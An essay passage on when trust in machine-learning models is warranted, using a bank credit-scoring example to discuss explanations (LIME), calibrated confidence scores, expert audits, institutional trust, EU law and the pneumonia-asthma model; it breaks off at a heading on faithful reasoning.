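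This example depends on the figure of 90 correct cases. The figure presumably comes from a test set, and the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk also had good test results. A doctor who insists on seeing how a model works may be protecting her patients as well as her own comfort. So Lipton's warning does not show that hospitals should ignore doctors' demands for transparency. It does mean that doctors' trust is valuable to patients only for its effect on their treatment, and a developer who reports only that doctors trust the model leaves out that effect.

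### Whose claim should come first

One answer is that the people who bear the harm should have the deciding voice. Trust involves accepting vulnerability, and the applicant is more vulnerable than anyone else in the table. The officer risks a reprimand for a bad loan, while the applicant may lose a house. She also has less choice. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats applicants as possible trusters of a credit model only "if they have a choice as to whether to use" it. Most do not, because even if they withdraw the application, the next lender probably uses a model too. An applicant therefore can't put pressure on the bank the way a customer can put pressure on a manufacturer by switching brands, and her view will have no weight unless somebody deliberately gives it some.

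The other answer favours the people who can judge the evidence. A refused applicant knows about only one decision, so she is poorly placed to tell whether a biased model or an accurate one refused her. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* adds that even a simple model may not help a layperson, because she can recognise good reasoning only if she already has some idea of what it looks like for that task. She could follow every branch of a small decision tree for medical diagnosis without knowing whether a doctor would agree with it. If the people with the most at stake had the final decision, they might reject models that would have treated them better than the officers did.

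These arguments support different kinds of authority. Someone has to choose what the model must do, such as whether "equal treatment" means equal error rates or equal approval rates. Knowledge of statistics helps to explain the drawbacks of each choice, but it can't show that one of them is fair, and the people who will bear those drawbacks have the better claim to a say. Someone also has to find out whether the model does what was chosen. The applicant's stake gives her no special insight into that question, so the judgment of an expert with the data should prevail even if she remains unconvinced.

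The division is not perfectly clean. Applicants disagree among themselves, since a rule that helps people with short histories may raise interest rates for everyone else. Experts also make choices that look technical but affect who gets a loan, such as how many test cases from a small group are enough. Still, the division helps show the problem in practice, which is that the bank usually makes both decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 articles from two conferences on AI ethics and found that research on trustworthiness often stresses technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. Such research is useful for deciding whether a model meets its contract, but less useful for deciding who should have written it.

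### Trusting through an expert

Since the applicant can't inspect the model, she might rely on somebody who can. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls this trust by proxy. An expert examines how the model reasons or behaves, and people without that expertise come to trust the model because of the expert's opinion.

The expert doesn't have to trust the model herself. An auditor who certifies the bank's model will never depend on it for a loan, so she accepts no vulnerability to it. She can assess it without relying on it, as a teacher can mark exam answers without relying on them. Her independence has advantages because she doesn't need the model to be good. But a mistake may not hurt her unless it exposes her to legal penalties or damages her reputation.

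Trust by proxy can be warranted, but only if information about the model reaches the person relying on the proxy. If the model began to misjudge people with short credit histories, the auditor would have to notice and report it, and the applicant would have to hear about it. The auditor might not report it if the bank pays her and can hire someone else next year. The applicant must therefore decide whether to trust the auditor, and the model's weights are irrelevant to that decision. Patients of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, for example, presumably assumed that somebody had checked her credentials.

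Experts must also be good at judging models, and there is limited evidence on whether they are. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an artificial experiment by Kaur and colleagues in 2020 showed that even data scientists can develop unwarranted trust in models, despite having some mathematical understanding of them. Smith-Renner and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different design. These experiments are several years old, and data scientists now have other tools and more warnings about such tools, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that training in machine learning prevents people from being swayed by a persuasive explanation.

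Few recent studies compare novices with experts. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) had people play a loan-approval game with advice from two models, one about 90 percent accurate and the other about 65 percent. Some saw no explanation, and others saw the important inputs, a more detailed account or an explanation they could question. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with one they could question. Sunny reports that explanations influenced novices most, while experts' trust was calibrated to both models.

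This result would be important if confirmed, but it needs testing in a larger experiment. The study had 15 participants, divided among four kinds of explanation and three levels of familiarity with AI, or little more than one person per combination. Sunny says the sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but detecting effects of that size across four separate groups would normally take well over a hundred people. The paper also gives the number of loan scenarios as 5 in one place and 15 per model in another, and its results section has no separate figures for novices and experts.

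In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals doing their real job, marking brief sleep disturbances in patients' recordings. The professionals worked without the model, with its suggestions, or with suggestions and explanations. When they used the model to check work they had already done, explanations improved their median performance in finding the right events by about 30 percent over suggestions alone. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

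Kraft and colleagues call the explained version a "white box", but it was the same neural network with post-hoc explanations and a display of its confidence, so the display may account for some of the gain. They also scored the professionals against the clinical standard used to train the model, so those who followed the model more closely would tend to score higher, whether or not the standard was right. The study included no novices, so it can't show what difference expertise made.

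Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, which found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians the most and did not significantly help experienced ones. Similarly, in Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who already knew the solution did best without an explanation. An expert who can judge the case directly has less to learn from an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

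Experts can still have a use for interpretability. In those studies they were making the decision, whereas an auditor has to find out how a model treats thousands of people, and knowing the right answer in one case does not tell her that. The sleep professionals gained most from explanations when they were reviewing and had more time, which is closer to an auditor's work, but with only eight participants this is weak evidence.

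### When someone else controls the model

A competent and honest expert could convince the applicant that the model is accurate and still leave her distrustful, because the bank decides what to do with the score. Shen distinguishes a person's trust in an AI system from what he calls human-AI-human trust, which arises when another person or a company uses the system on that person. He compares this to two countries with nuclear weapons, which may each be sure that the other's missiles work as advertised but not be reassured by it.

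He divides the problem into three judgements. At the bank, these are the bank's trust in the model, the applicant's trust in the model and the applicant's trust in the bank. The first two can differ because the parties have seen different evidence. In Shen's example, a developer trusts a system to be accurate and fair, and so lets it act largely without supervision. A user who has seen other evidence agrees that it is accurate but doubts that it is fair. She would like more human oversight, but the developer controls that setting, so her only option is to stop using the product.

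More openness would settle some of these disputes. Shen recommends regulation, insight into engineering practices and, for people at the bottom of his ladder, at least being told that a model is involved. But he accepts that people who have seen the same evidence may still disagree about what it shows, which cases matter or how bad a failure would be. In the example with the 88 percent chance of repayment, the applicant and the bank could agree on every number and still disagree in these ways.

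Shen also thinks that developers, not end users, should turn tests and explanations into usable evidence. He compares developers to lawyers, who arrange the evidence and explain the law, and users to a jury, which draws its own conclusions. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out the opposing lawyer. Juries hear from two sides because a single advocate, however honest, will choose the evidence that favours the client. If the bank's developer prepares all the evidence about the credit model, the applicant hears only the bank's side. An auditor working for a regulator or a consumer group could present the other side, if the bank were required to let them run the model themselves.

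The applicant's trust in the bank can also do harm. Shen observes that strong trust between people lets them skip the difficult job of assessing an AI system. A customer who has banked at the same branch for 30 years may accept a refusal without question because she trusts the manager, who may know no more about the model than she does.

### The public and its institutions

The applicant at least knows that somebody has judged her. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) discusses people who encounter AI inside other products and services, often without noticing. Knowles and Richards write that the public are "not users of AI; they are subject to AI". A person might be able to study one model with enough help, but nobody can study every model that affects them in a given week.

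Knowles and Richards borrow their solution from sociology, mainly from Anthony Giddens. People in complex societies cannot get to know every doctor, pilot and banker they depend on, so they trust a system of rules and penalties to keep most of them competent and honest. Knowles and Richards propose that the public relates to AI in the same way, as an institution. By this they mean the whole arrangement that sets and enforces rules for organisations such as Google or a bank, not the organisations themselves. A harmful model therefore counts as a failure of that arrangement as well as of the company that built it.

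For such trust to grow, people must be able to see the arrangement working. They need signs they understand, such as the white coat that identifies a doctor in a hospital. They also need to know which norms apply and to see that breaking them has consequences. Somebody must have the power to enforce the norms, with checks on that power. For credit, this might mean a certificate with a known meaning, a published rule against discriminatory scoring and a regulator that has made a bank withdraw a model.

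Auditors would do much of the practical work by reading documentation. Companies already document how they tested a model, what it is for and what data trained it, but mostly for their own staff or customers. Knowles and Richards want documents that outside auditors can use, with agreed statistical evidence for terms such as fairness. They also want something like case law, a record of past decisions about which systems were acceptable, so that auditors looking at similar credit models would reach similar verdicts.

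Explanations for the public have no direct place in this account. Knowles and Richards suggest that telling the public how a model works would erode trust, because it implies that people have to check for themselves. They infer this from their theory and do not test it. The claim also applies to explanations of a model's inner workings, not to the reasons for a particular decision. Knowles and Richards agree that people should be able to challenge AI systems, and they see lawsuits as a way to build up case law. People need those reasons to bring such a challenge, for example when they want to sue a bank that refused them.

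Public trust in institutions faces the same test as an officer's trust in a model. Suppose a regulator loses half its staff and its audits become mere paperwork, while banks keep displaying the same certificate. If the public trusts the certificate as much as before, its trust is no better grounded than that of the officer who liked the elegant interface. Knowles and Richards require that certificates reflect genuine audits, and they list self-certification and quietly burying bad systems among the practices that damage trust. But ordinary people can't tell a real audit from a sham and depend on journalists, courts and rival experts to expose the sham, so institutional trust is safest where several bodies with different interests can examine the same model.

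Visible enforcement might also backfire. Onora O'Neill's warning that tighter control can endanger public trust applies here, because whenever a regulator announces that it has caught a harmful model, people also learn that harmful models are in use. Knowles and Richards propose balancing such announcements with accounts of AI's benefits. That could work or it could look like advertising, and nobody can tell which from the theory alone.

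Auditors must also examine the system around the model. Knowles and Richards point out that a system with a biased component can be trustworthy if a person reliably corrects for the bias, and that a sound component does not guarantee a sound system. An auditor who tested only the credit model could pass a bank whose officers override the good scores of applicants they dislike.

### How the law chooses

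Legislators have made different choices about which of these people should receive an explanation. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Shen describes it, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the main factors that affected the score, whether or not the applicant or anyone else trusts the model.

European data protection law also gives the decision subject limited protection. Shen noted in 2022 that the provisions people call a "right to explanation" cover decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read narrowly, they would not help the applicant if a loan officer made the final decision, even if the officer approved every score without looking. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on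 it.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses two audiences. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations deploying them, in this example the bank and its officers, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, the applicant can ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if a decision based on the system significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. That article doesn't give her a right to see the system's weights, which most applicants would find less useful than the explanation.

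A right to reasons does little for a person who cannot recognise that she has been wronged. Knowles and Richards note that laws on discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI in principle but are hard to enforce. A model can disadvantage a group through inputs that nobody would suspect, so the group's members may never think of going to court. A loan applicant with a short credit history sees only her own refusal. Finding the pattern requires comparing thousands of decisions, which is a job for an examiner with access to the bank's records.

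Lipton argues that for people to contest an individual decision, the explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. This standard requires more than a list of factors. "Insufficient credit profile" fails it because no document could refute it. "Six late payments since January" meets the first half because the applicant can bring statements that show only two. The bank meets the second half if the officer then has to correct the file and score it again.

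## Trusting one decision and trusting the model

An applicant who proves that she made two late payments, not six, can get one decision corrected, but that doesn't settle whether the bank should keep using the model that scored her. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. The loan officer has to decide whether to trust a prediction each time she opens a file, while the bank has to decide whether to trust the model when buying it and again after each retraining.

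### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME, the tool Ribeiro and colleagues built, explains one prediction at a time and needs no access to the model's internals. It first divides the case into components a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of copies, each with some components removed at random, and runs the model on every copy. To these predictions it fits a simple model, a weighted sum of a few components, and counts copies more heavily if they closely resemble the original. The weights in the sum are the explanation.

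To fit the simple model, LIME makes this total as small as it can:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the black box's prediction for it, and g(z) is the simple model's prediction. The weight π(z) shrinks rapidly as the copy differs more from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of components in the sum, because nobody could understand an explanation with hundreds of them.

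Suppose the bank's neural network puts an applicant's risk of default at 60 percent. "Removing" a fact means replacing it with a typical value. The risk falls to 30 percent without her late payments, to 50 percent without her high debt ratio and to 20 percent without either. All four results fit a simple sum that starts at 20 and adds 30 for the late payments and 10 for the debt. LIME would report that the late payments counted three times as much as the debt. If the risk without either had been 5 percent, no such sum would fit all four results, and LIME would give the most weight to the copies closest to her real file.

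LIME can fail if the components leave out what the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of image patches can explain. A weighted sum may also fit the model badly even close to the original case, though LIME can measure the error and report this to the user.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations would expose it. For training, they chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

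They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same predictions with LIME's explanations.

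| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations lowered trust in a faulty classifier, and the students' answers suggest that they understood the fault. But at least one student noticed the problem and still trusted the classifier, since three trusted it and only two failed to mention the background. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so we can't tell whether explanations would have lowered trust in that one too.

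When the classifier labelled a wolf in snow "wolf", a student would have been right to trust that answer, but would still have been wrong to trust the classifier in general and recommend it to a wildlife park.

Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a single explanation is not enough for judging a whole model. Since nobody can read thousands of explanations, they added a method for choosing a few. It scores each component's importance by how much it contributes to explanations across all the cases. It then picks cases one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most importance not yet covered.

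They tested this on two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned accidental clues, such as the word "Posting" in message headers. It correctly classified 94.0 percent of the posts in its test set but only 57.3 percent of web pages from elsewhere. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6 and 69.0 percent. Crowd workers who read a few explained predictions from each classifier were good at picking the one that worked better on the web pages, and they did even better when the method chose the examples than when the examples were random.

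One strange explanation in such a sample may be enough to reject a model, but the sample can still miss a fault. If a fault shows in 5 percent of the bank's files, ten explanations chosen at random will all look normal about 60 percent of the time, so ten sensible explanations are not enough to approve the model.

### Which cases a model gets right

Lipton makes the point that it matters which cases a model gets right, as well as how many. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* gives an extreme example, a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal.

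Suppose that 500 of 1,000 loan applicants are salaried and 500 are self-employed. The model predicts whether each applicant will repay or default. It is correct for 450 of the salaried applicants (90 percent) and 50 of the self-employed (10 percent), or 500 in total. Another model is also correct for 500, but its errors are random. The officer, working alone, would be correct for 70 percent of each group.

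| What the officer does | Correct if errors follow the pattern | Correct if errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every prediction | 500 | 500 |
| Ignores the model | 700 | 700 |
| Follows it for salaried applicants and uses her own judgement for the rest | 800 | 600 |
| Follows it for salaried applicants and reverses it for the rest | 900 | 500 |

The officer would do best to ignore both models unless she knows the pattern, which would let her get 900 decisions right with a model that is no more accurate overall than a coin toss. If a model's errors are random, no explanation could help her choose which predictions to follow, because nothing in an applicant's file is connected to whether the prediction is right. An explanation could at most show her that its predictions are no better than guesses, so that she stops using the model.

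*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that trust in a model's correctness means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, not trusting its general performance. This goes too far, since a model that was right 95 times in 100 would deserve some trust even if its five errors were random. The bank could also find the pattern in its repayment records, without any explanation, if somebody thought to separate the self-employed from the rest.

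People are not always good at learning such patterns from experience. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. An officer who has watched the model do well with salaried applicants might therefore expect it to do well with everyone.

Those who do learn the pattern can sometimes work around it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a combat game with an AI that researchers had sabotaged. In one version, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could use their own units to lure enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one.

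Updating a model can make the pattern a person has learned out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats trust as a person's mental model of which inputs the AI gets right, and examines how developers can update a system without making that mental model wrong. Suppose retraining raises the bank's model from 50 to 80 percent accuracy, with 80 percent of its predictions right in each group. An officer who still reverses its predictions for the self-employed now gets 500 decisions right, 100 for the self-employed and 400 for the other group, down from 900 before the update.

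### Properties of decisions and properties of models

The European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI include accuracy, resistance to attack, avoiding unfair bias and a means of redress. A person can check whether a single decision comes with a means of redress, but would need to see many decisions to find bias. The table sorts seven properties on which trust might rest by where they can be observed.

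| Property | Where it shows | Question at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | One decision | Did this borrower repay? |
| Stated reasons | One decision | What counted against this applicant? |
| Openness to challenge | One decision | Can she have a wrong entry corrected and her file scored again? |
| Error rate | Many decisions | How many applicants does the model misjudge? |
| Equal treatment of groups | Many decisions | Does it misjudge some groups more often? |
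| Robustness | The model | Could a trivial or dishonest change to a file reverse the result? |
| Transparency | The model | Can a person follow how it works? |

Robustness is a property of the model because it concerns inputs the model may not have received yet. Lipton describes image classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures but misclassify pictures that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. The error rate on ordinary pictures would not reveal this. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, study a tool that maps a whole dataset and marks the cases where the model is unsure or where an attacker could probably mislead it.

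The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. The officer can ask whether one refusal would stand if income changed by one dollar, which is a question about robustness in a single case.

Good properties at one level don't guarantee good properties at another. Suppose the model refuses applicants from one district if their debt ratio is above 35 percent, but refuses applicants from elsewhere only if it is above 45 percent. The bank tells a woman from that district with a ratio of 40 percent that it refused her because of her debt. The reason is true, and she can check the figure and challenge it if it is wrong. Every refusal in the district could come with a reason like this, and only a comparison with other districts would show that the model holds applicants there to a stricter limit.

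Good results across many decisions don't protect every individual either. A lending model that misjudges 10 percent of each group has equal error rates, but it may still refuse an applicant who would have repaid.

A transparent and robust model can still be useless. For example, anybody can follow a rule that approves everyone born in an even-numbered year. Changing credit limits won't affect its decisions, and it approves about half of almost any large group, but it can't predict who will repay.

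### Decision support and delegation

Which of these properties matters most depends on how people use the model. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) distinguishes cooperative tasks, such as decision support, from delegative tasks, such as autonomous driving. A person using decision support has to judge case by case how far to rely on the system, while a person delegating a task has to decide whether to trust the system as a whole.

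The officer uses the model for decision support. If the bank also let the model approve small loans overnight, it would be delegating those decisions, and nobody would read an explanation before the money was paid out. The bank would need to know the model's error rate, what the errors cost, whether they fell mainly on one group, and how easily applicants could trick the model. Explanations could still help developers find faults before the model is used and help applicants complain about its decisions.

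Experience with single cases can mislead people about the whole system. Honeycutt and colleagues had people give feedback on a simulated system that located objects in images. Participants thought its accuracy fell over time, although it never changed. In similar experiments with a system that identified the topics of texts, participants thought accuracy rose when it had not changed. Before delegating to the model, the bank should therefore check its records as well as ask the officer for her impression.

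Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both kinds of decision in the same people. In their trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players in nine teams played with AI teammates. On some questions, an AI could answer without consulting anyone, and a wrong answer shut its team out of the question. A team could prevent the AI from answering only by muting it in advance. On other questions, the players gave their own answer, saw the answers of two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

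One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence when given a description of a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it. But a muted AI still gave suggestions on the questions the team answered together, so players could stop it from acting alone and still use its suggestions.

Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, but they made only 9 percent of muting decisions at the best moment and 73 percent too late. On the questions they answered together, the players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time and their final answers 81.7 percent. The tasks differed, so these figures don't show that one kind of trust is easier. But a team deciding whether to mute an AI could judge it only by the AI's past performance, while a team looking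 at a suggested answer could sometimes recognise it as correct.

### Could confidence scores replace explanations?

If the officer only needs to know how far to trust one prediction, a confidence score might be more useful than an explanation. A confidence score is a model's estimate of the chance that its prediction is right. The scores are calibrated if, for example, predictions with a score of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. The bank's credit score is already much like this, because it is a probability of repayment.

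Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, each participant chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Participants who saw the model's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, while those who did not see the scores chose it about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores had the same effect when participants had to choose without seeing what the model had predicted.

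In another experiment, nine people saw how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, and their trust did not follow the model's confidence. Nine people are too few to show that explanations can't help. The task also differed from the one with the huskies, where the explanations exposed a fault in the model. Here the model was reasonably sound, and people had to infer its uncertainty about one case from a chart of contributions.

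The scores still did not improve people's decisions, probably because the cases with low scores were hard for people too. Participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own and the model was right 75 percent of the time, so when participants distrusted the model, they had no better prediction of their own to use. A low score is more useful to an officer who has information the model lacks, such as the fact that an applicant has just lost her job.

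But extra knowledge also creates a problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated scores can keep a rational person from making the best decisions. They assume that a rational person who would lend at one score would also lend at a higher one, if nothing else changed.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The model gives 100 applicants a 60 percent chance of repaying and another 100 an 80 percent chance. Exactly 60 of the first group and 80 of the second would repay. The officer has doubts about some applicants in each group.

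| Model's score | Officer's own view | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 60% | Favourable | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 80% | Favourable | 80 | 72 (90%) |

The officer's doubts about applicants who score 60 concern late payments, which the model has already counted, so they add no information, but her doubts about applicants who score 80 concern lost jobs, which the model does not take into account. If the bank gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one, it should lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 50 percent. When the officer is doubtful, she should therefore lend to applicants who score 60 and refuse those who score 80, but she would be unlikely to discover this rule.

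Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the model's scores separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The 20 doubtful applicants would then get a score of 40, and a higher score would again be a better reason to lend. The bank would have to record the officer's opinion before showing her the score. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) found, in an online card game with 703 participants, that people did better when the AI's confidence fitted their own more closely in this sense, and that adjusting the scores this way helped.

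A calibrated score can also be uninformative. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* notes that calibrated probabilities can reveal where a model is reliable, just as an explanation can. But if the model that misjudged the self-employed showed "50 percent" beside every prediction, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, and the officer would learn nothing about that pattern of errors.

Confidence scores from different systems may not be comparable either. When Gor and colleagues' trivia teams relied on these scores to revise an answer, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time. Players were 12 percent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when explanations cited specific clues in the question, but this was an observed association, not a controlled comparison. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

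The choice between a number and an explanation also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested people with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. On visual puzzles, people did about equally well whether they saw only the AI's answer or also saw an explanation or probabilities. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, people who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5 percent right, compared with 47.0 percent for those who saw probabilities and 48.5 percent for those who saw the answer alone. Each group had only 20 people, but the explanation's advantage was large. This fits Fok and Weld's view of explanations, since a verbal argument about logic is easier to check than an account of a visual pattern.

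Cohen and colleagues also calculated how often a decision rule would have been right on the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It would have been right 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the people who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule still needs a test with new people, because the researchers calculated this result afterwards from the same participants' answers. A bank could use a similar rule to approve clear cases automatically and send the rest to the officer.

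A credit prediction is harder to check than a logic question, so the officer would probably learn more about how far to trust it from a well-calibrated score than from an explanation. But explanations have other uses that a score can't replace. A classifier that relies on snow can misclassify a husky in a snowfield with high confidence, and the score would not reveal the cause of the error. A score also would not help the applicant contest the decision, because no document could refute a confidence of 82 percent.

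## Trust based on how a model reasons

A credit model can be 82 percent confident because of an applicant's late payments or her postcode, and the number is the same either way. To tell which, a loan officer has to look at how the model reached its score. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls trust intrinsic when it comes from seeing that a model reasons as it should. The paper compares this to trusting a doctor more because she cites respectable studies. Her patient doesn't have to understand the studies, as long as he knows they are respectable and support what she says.

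### The argument and its premises

The paper sets two conditions for intrinsic trust. The person has to grasp the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to match her prior idea of good reasoning for the task. To conclude from this that she is right to trust the model, the argument needs four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, so it correctly reports how the model reached its output.
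2. The person understands the explanation.
3. Her expectations about good reasoning for this task are sound.
4. A model whose reasoning meets those expectations is likely to keep its contract, for example to score applicants accurately.

If all four are true, the officer's trust is warranted, because a fault in the model's reasoning would appear in the explanation and she would recognise it. But any one premise can be false while the others are true. The explanation might cite late payments when the network used the postcode, or the officer might misread it. She might wrongly believe that people who rent their homes are unreliable, and so approve of a model that counts renting against them. Or the model might use the right facts but give them the wrong weights. Even if the argument succeeded, intrinsic trust would not be the only good kind, and Shen thinks people can do without it.

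### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

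The team also trained a less accurate system that expressed its predictions as readable rules. One rule predicted a *lower* risk of dying for patients with asthma, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

Test data could not have revealed the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of the asthma patients in the records died and that 20 percent would have died if sent home. The patients in the test set came from the same hospitals and got the same care, so a model that predicts 5 percent looks accurate. A developer who corrected the prediction to 20 percent would get a worse test result. More records of the same kind would only confirm the 5 percent figure. Revealing the problem would require data on asthma patients whom hospitals send home, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting it would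 be unethical.

The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the pattern because the rule-based system had; nobody found it by looking inside the networks. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they still decided not to use a network because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

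For their own study, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of model that is both readable and accurate. It has this form:

g(risk) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β is a constant and g is a fixed conversion from a probability to a score. Each fᵢ is a curve that shows how one fact about the patient, such as age, raises or lowers the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. Because the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can examine them one at a time. The pneumonia model had terms for 46 single facts and 10 pairs. It again learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time an expert could see the pattern on a graph and delete the term or redraw its curve.

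The premises of the argument hold unusually well here. The graphs are the model itself, so they represent it accurately. Doctors can read them, and doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A model that treats asthma as making pneumonia less dangerous would clearly be unsafe for deciding whom to send home.

However, the doctors gained a good reason to distrust the model. To trust it, somebody would have to check all 56 terms and know what each should look like. Some are hard to judge. For example, the model also treats chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they would investigate before editing the terms.

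In this case, the main advantage of inspection over testing is that a doctor who looks through the graphs will come across the asthma term even if she doesn't suspect a problem. A tester might have caught the problem without seeing inside any model, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predictions. But she would have thought to do this only if she already suspected asthma.

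Whether the asthma term is a fault also depends on the contract. Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get, and asthma patients do fare better under that care. A hospital deciding whether to provide the care needs to know how they would fare without it, so the same reasoning can be dangerous there.

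### Choosing models that people can read

The team in the 1990s had to choose between a readable model and a more accurate one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) cites Cynthia Rudin's 2019 work for the distinction between designing a model to be interpretable and trying to interpret a black box. Rudin favours interpretable design for high-stakes decisions, and the premise about faithfulness is a good reason to agree with her. Suppose a tool explains a black box correctly in 90 of 100 cases. A judge or loan officer who reads one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the 10 bad ones. They wouldn't have this problem if the model itself were readable.

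In Caruana and colleagues' results, readable models predicted almost as well as less readable ones, contrary to the usual objection that they predict less well. The table gives the AUC of each method on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

| Method | Readable | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
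| Curves for single facts | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves for single facts and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model with pairs came first on pneumonia and was almost level with the best black box on readmission. Both tasks used inputs that already had names, such as age and heart rate, and the bank's four inputs are of the same kind. A bank that uses a neural network should therefore have to show that it predicts better by enough to justify the loss of transparency. The result doesn't apply to photographs, where the inputs are single pixels and a person could learn nothing about huskies from a curve for each one.

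Readable models also need care. If the hospital deleted the asthma term and retrained the model, some of the pattern might return through wheezing, another of the 46 facts. Lipton's example of flu and vaccination similarly shows that the apparent effect of one input can depend on which others the model has.

### Is written reasoning faithful?

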